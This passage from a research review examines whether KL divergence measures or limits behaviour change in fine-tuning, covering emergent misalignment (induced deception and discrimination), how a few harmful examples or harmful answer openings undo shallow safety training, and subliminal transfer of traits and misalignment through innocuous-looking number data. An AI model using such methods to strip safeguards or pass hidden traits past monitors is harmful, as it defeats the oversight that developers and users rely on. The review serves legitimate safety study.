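All of these results depend on a test that has drawn a lot of criticism in the past year. Domingues and colleagues summarize two of the criticisms. Dickson found that misalignment rates are very sensitive to the format of the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold changes the rate substantially, and that the test doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability.

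Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, to deal with this. Its 3,202 items cover eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and it measures ability separately. It leaves out items from the subject a model was trained on and compares most of the harmful datasets with a harmless version that has the same prompts. Models trained on the harmless versions hardly changed, so the harmful answers cause the effect.

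Betley's eight questions were a decent measure of how much a model had changed overall, with a correlation of 0.84, but they were much worse at showing what had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on Betley's questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the EMERGE scale. Fine-tuning on wrong maths answers also produced a score of zero but raised deception by 0.31.

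This matters for the KL result because Kaczér and colleagues relied on Betley's questions. A model trained with the penalty could score 2% on them and still have become more deceptive. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the models' answers with a stronger judge, and the ranking of the methods held, but a better judge can't detect behavior that the questions don't elicit.

Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift in EMERGE, at 0.565, but it also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The two newest models shifted least, Gemma-4-31B by 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left parts of most of its layers untouched, so these results don't establish that newer models are more robust.

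Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether the phenomenon is robust. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also found that sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with changes in behavior.

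The title overstates the finding, since Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment and tested only one model. They cast doubt on the claim that a little good data quickly reverses it. Wang and colleagues reported a full recovery after about 200 harmless examples. That result now needs a check on answer length, and the same check would be worth making for the data-mixing results.

### How much the KL result establishes

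The best evidence that a KL penalty can limit which dispositions fine-tuning installs still comes from Kaczér et al. They fine-tuned models on the same data with and without the penalty, and the penalty reduced broad misalignment by at least 86% in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Soligo et al. and Azarbal et al. separately found similar effects. These results suggest that a KL penalty restrains a model's character and not only its style.

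The evidence is narrow, though. The two models have 7 and 32 billion parameters and belong to one old model family. Each result against misalignment comes from a single run. The paper reports broad misalignment rates of both 2.2% and 3.0% for one setting, λ = 0.1 on legal advice, which gives a rough idea of the noise. All the harmful training was supervised, whereas developers use KL penalties mostly in reinforcement learning. The one reinforcement learning experiment was on harmless maths, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have stopped the misalignment that Wang and colleagues produced in o3-mini.

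The biggest gap is that none of these comparisons shows at what KL, in nats, the persona appears. Kaczér and colleagues give the penalty coefficients but not the KL that any run reached, and the other comparisons are also between penalty strengths.

The event bound gives a minimum KL divergence for these shifts. In the smaller model, training on legal advice without a penalty raised misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to 25.3%, which takes at least 1.2 nats per answer. With the penalty, the rate reached 2.2%, which takes at least 0.05 nats. The actual divergences could be far higher, because the models' style and coherence changed too. These minimums are also for the test questions, while the penalty applied to the training text. Scoring the trained models' answers to both the test questions and the training prompts with the original model would show how many nats the persona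 took and how much of that the penalty could have registered.

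## Whether measured KL tracks how much behavior has changed

The persona experiments don't settle whether KL increases as behavior changes more. If it does, developers could use KL to estimate how much behavior has changed, even where it provides no guarantees. The best evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

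In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks such as coding and general knowledge. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier abilities.

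Finding out what predicts the loss required far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so they built a toy version. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. The network could name any digit of the right parity, so "4" was a correct answer for a picture of an 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

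Forgetting followed the same curve in supervised and reinforcement learning runs when plotted against the network's KL from its original version, measured on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the R² was 0.71.

They also tested the idea by changing the labels used in supervised training. If low KL is what protects old abilities, supervised training on labels close to the original network's outputs should preserve them as well as reinforcement learning does. For each picture, they calculated "oracle" labels, the closest in KL to the original network's outputs among all labels that are always correct. These keep the network's own proportions among the correct digits and drop the incorrect ones. (The printed formula puts the original network first, which makes the KL infinite for any labels that are always correct,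 but minimizing over the correct digits alone gives these proportions.) Training on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, but labels that resemble the network's existing outputs probably also keep it close to the original network in other ways. One of the ordinary supervised runs labeled every even digit "0". If the original network spread its answers evenly over the five even digits, learning those labels requires a KL of ln 5 = 1.61 nats, while learning the oracle labels requires almost none.

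### A less regular relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison at about the same time. They too found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but their KL figures fit the pattern less well. They estimated KL on 100 examples from the new task and found a correlation of 0.52 with the average loss on other tasks. Each cell below gives the KL, then the loss in percentage points:

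| Model and new task | Supervised, model's own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
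| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But between the two supervised methods, the run with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL tracks forgetting even less well across tasks. Qwen lost 0.9 points when it learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning at a KL of 34.9, but 14 points when it learned general knowledge from its own answers at a KL of 3.0.

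The correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, so it isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.96, which Shenfeld and colleagues got by fitting a curve. The huge KLs for arithmetic also distort the straight-line fit. But taking the logarithm of the KLs in the table only raises the correlation to 0.62, so the outliers explain just part of the disagreement. KL seems useful for distinguishing a gentle training method from a harsh one but poor for ranking runs that are more alike.

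Both groups attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own samples. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their GRPO runs, and forgetting barely changed except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions. So the low KL in these runs came mostly from the training method, not the penalty.

Neither of two recent papers explains why KL on a new task should predict behavior on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL measured on text from the old task, so a small KL on the new task limits forgetting only if the two kinds of text are similar. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation between KL and forgetting. Developers can at best use KL on the new task as a rule of thumb.

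### Losing old skills and gaining new aims

Both groups measured KL with the original model as the first argument, whereas the usual penalty puts the fine-tuned model first. In the toy task, KL in the usual direction predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93.

It makes sense that the original-first KL predicted forgetting best, since it is sensitive to outputs that training removes, as the earlier refusal example showed. But it increases little when training adds new ones, so it is a poor way to detect new aims. Suppose training inserts a new behavior into 10% of responses and leaves the rest unchanged. The original-first KL is then at most −ln(0.9) = 0.105 nats, however rare the behavior was in the original model. With the trained policy first, the KL is 1.06 nats if the original model showed the behavior once in a million responses, and higher if the behavior was rarer.

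Forgetting is also a different kind of change from acquiring a new objective. A model that gets worse at coding may still pursue the same objectives as before, while the planner that switched from destination A to destination B acquired a new objective without losing any skill. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* cover abilities such as common sense and coding, so a purchasing assistant could keep its scores on all of them while steering business to supplier A.

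Chen and colleagues came a little closer to testing goals, because two of their tests measured whether the models still handled harmful requests safely. However, their overall correlation uses an average over all the tests, and a model that stops refusing is still losing an old behavior. Neither group plotted KL against any measure of a new goal.

### Where in a response the KL sits

A single KL figure also doesn't show which parts of a response changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this for safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained versions, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of an answer, they computed the KL between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the pretrained model's.

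The KL was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had taught the models to open with a refusal but had hardly changed how they would continue a harmful answer already begun.

The first few words of an answer had a large effect on the rest. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Starting the chat models' answers with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

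Safety training was just as easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama chat model's harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first tokens again changed most. By the event bound, a change of that size requires at least 3.3 nats per response, so a budget of 20 nats might not have prevented it.

Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the fact that reinforcement learning scores only responses that the model itself writes. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, harmful openings almost never appear in training, so the model doesn't learn to recover from them. Whole-episode KL has the same limitation, because it averages over text that the trained policy writes.

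These are old models, and other training methods affect later tokens more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Few tokens change in reasoning training

Reinforcement learning on maths also barely changes a model's predictions at most tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. At each token of the trained models' answers, the team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL of the two models' distributions from their mean. This divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for one recipe and more than 83% for the other, which had no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

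Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so these results can't be converted into KL values. By this measure, a token that training made a million times more likely would look much the same as one it made a thousand times more likely.

The team then had the original model write answers to competition problems, but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two diverged strongly. For the first recipe, about 38 substitutions per answer, or 4% of tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. Substituting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy back to 8%.

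*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that correcting 1.0% to 4.1% of the original model's tokens reproduces the trained model's accuracy exactly. The experiment's design guarantees this match. Both models always chose their most likely token, and the procedure replaced the original model's choice wherever the trained model preferred another, so the resulting text is the trained model's own answer. The informative result is the low percentage of corrections, which shows that the two models rarely choose different tokens. The Alibaba team's result has a milder version of the same problem, since substituting every strongly divergent token also produces text close to the trained model's.

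### How one early token redirects the rest

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test, in which the trained model contributed only the first word of each answer. Their original model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain from training.

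A single word can do this because each token a model writes becomes part of the input for every later token. "Alright" presumably appears more often before a patiently worked solution than before a bare answer, so the model continues in that style. Continuing then adds little KL, as with the latent policies described earlier.

The KL from a changed opening almost disappears when averaged over thousands of tokens. Logging the largest per-token KLs and their positions, as well as the mean, would help developers spot such changes.

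The opening accounted for only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions. This raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the original model's usual length, so 4% is still around 250 substitutions per answer.

We also can't tell from a large divergence at a token what the decision was about. The Alibaba team noticed that many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different reasoning. To learn what a divergent token does, we have to let the model continue from it and see what it writes.

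### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the safety and maths experiments, the training at least concerned the behavior that changed. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of their work. The procedure has four steps:

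1. Give a model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of random number sequences.
3. Remove anything that mentions the trait or has the wrong format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers.

The student then tends to name the teacher's favorite animal as its own. Cloud and colleagues reported this kind of transfer for animal preferences and misalignment, using numbers, code and written reasoning as training data.

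Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the animal result on Qwen2.5-7B and found that preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. A student trained on numbers from a teacher primed to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. This gap implies a KL of at least 5.3 nats between the two students on those questions. Yet a simple classifier scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing, at distinguishing the sequences of a teacher that favored pandas from the control sequences.

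The effect is uneven. For some animals, training a model on the numbers associated with that animal made the model less likely to favor it, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced the transfer to a minority of tokens. Teachers with different favorite animals would write a different next number at about 5% to 18% of tokens. Training a student only on these "divergence tokens" still transferred the trait, while training it on all the other tokens transferred little or nothing. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found the signal even more concentrated, with five tokens accounting for about two thirds or more of the total in an average sequence.

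Schrodi and colleagues call the effect fragile because rewording the prompts or mixing data from different teachers mostly suppressed it. But in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) reworded the prompts for maths solutions and found that the trait still transferred in many cases.

Yanagisawa and colleagues got better results from a KL penalty on the training answers, again with the original model first in the divergence. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first pass through the data, then reduced it to zero. Across five models trained on numbers, the average rise in the probability of naming the target animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With training on maths solutions, it fell from 3.3 to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement at maths.

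The timing of the penalty mattered in another experiment, in which a student learned maths from solutions written in French. Without a penalty, the student answered English questions in French 75% of the time. Applying the penalty only during the last pass reduced this to 39%, while applying it only during the first pass reduced it to 7%, close to the student's rate before training. So two runs with the same penalty coefficient can produce very different behavior.

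These results cover only preferences and style. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment, but couldn't do it reliably enough to test the penalty. But more complicated behavior can be transmitted. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student trained on number sequences containing neither names nor French partly learned to answer in French after a female name.

### Distance between outputs and distance between weights

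Subliminal learning is hard to explain from outputs alone. The effect has appeared reliably only when teacher and student start from the same weights, so the numbers aren't a code that works on any model. Cloud and colleagues theorize that when the two models share starting weights, a small step toward the teacher's outputs on any data also moves the student's weights in a direction that brings it closer to the teacher on other data.

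In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a small digit-reading network with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained a student network only to match a teacher network's spare outputs on images of random noise, but the student still read 55% of real digits correctly. When they repeated the training and removed from each update the part that also improved digit reading, accuracy fell to 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

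In both versions, the KL between student and teacher on the spare outputs fell along curves that looked identical, so monitoring that KL alone would not have shown which student could read. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty, which worked well in language models, barely helped here. It slowed the learning at first, but the student still reached 49%.

KL limits changes in behavior only on the prompts where it is measured. Weight distance doesn't depend on the prompts, and a distance of zero guarantees identical behavior on every prompt. But we can't generally infer from weight distance how much behavior has changed. Small changes to some weights can change behavior a lot. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

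This may be why weight distance did poorly as a gauge. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, three measures of weight distance predicted forgetting with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. *CFA* (2026) also found that forgetting in models that handle images and text followed changes in outputs more than the size of the weight change. Even counting which weights changed can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues saw reinforcement learning leave many weights unchanged, but this turned out to be a rounding effect. With a more precise number format, no weights were left unchanged, and performance stayed the same.

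Distances between internal activations have a different problem, which is that similar internal changes can accompany different behavior. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared students whose teachers loved owls, hated them or only thought about them. All three groups came to represent unrelated images as more owl-like, by similar amounts. But students of the owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favorite animal 9% of the time, while students of the owl-hating teachers never did.
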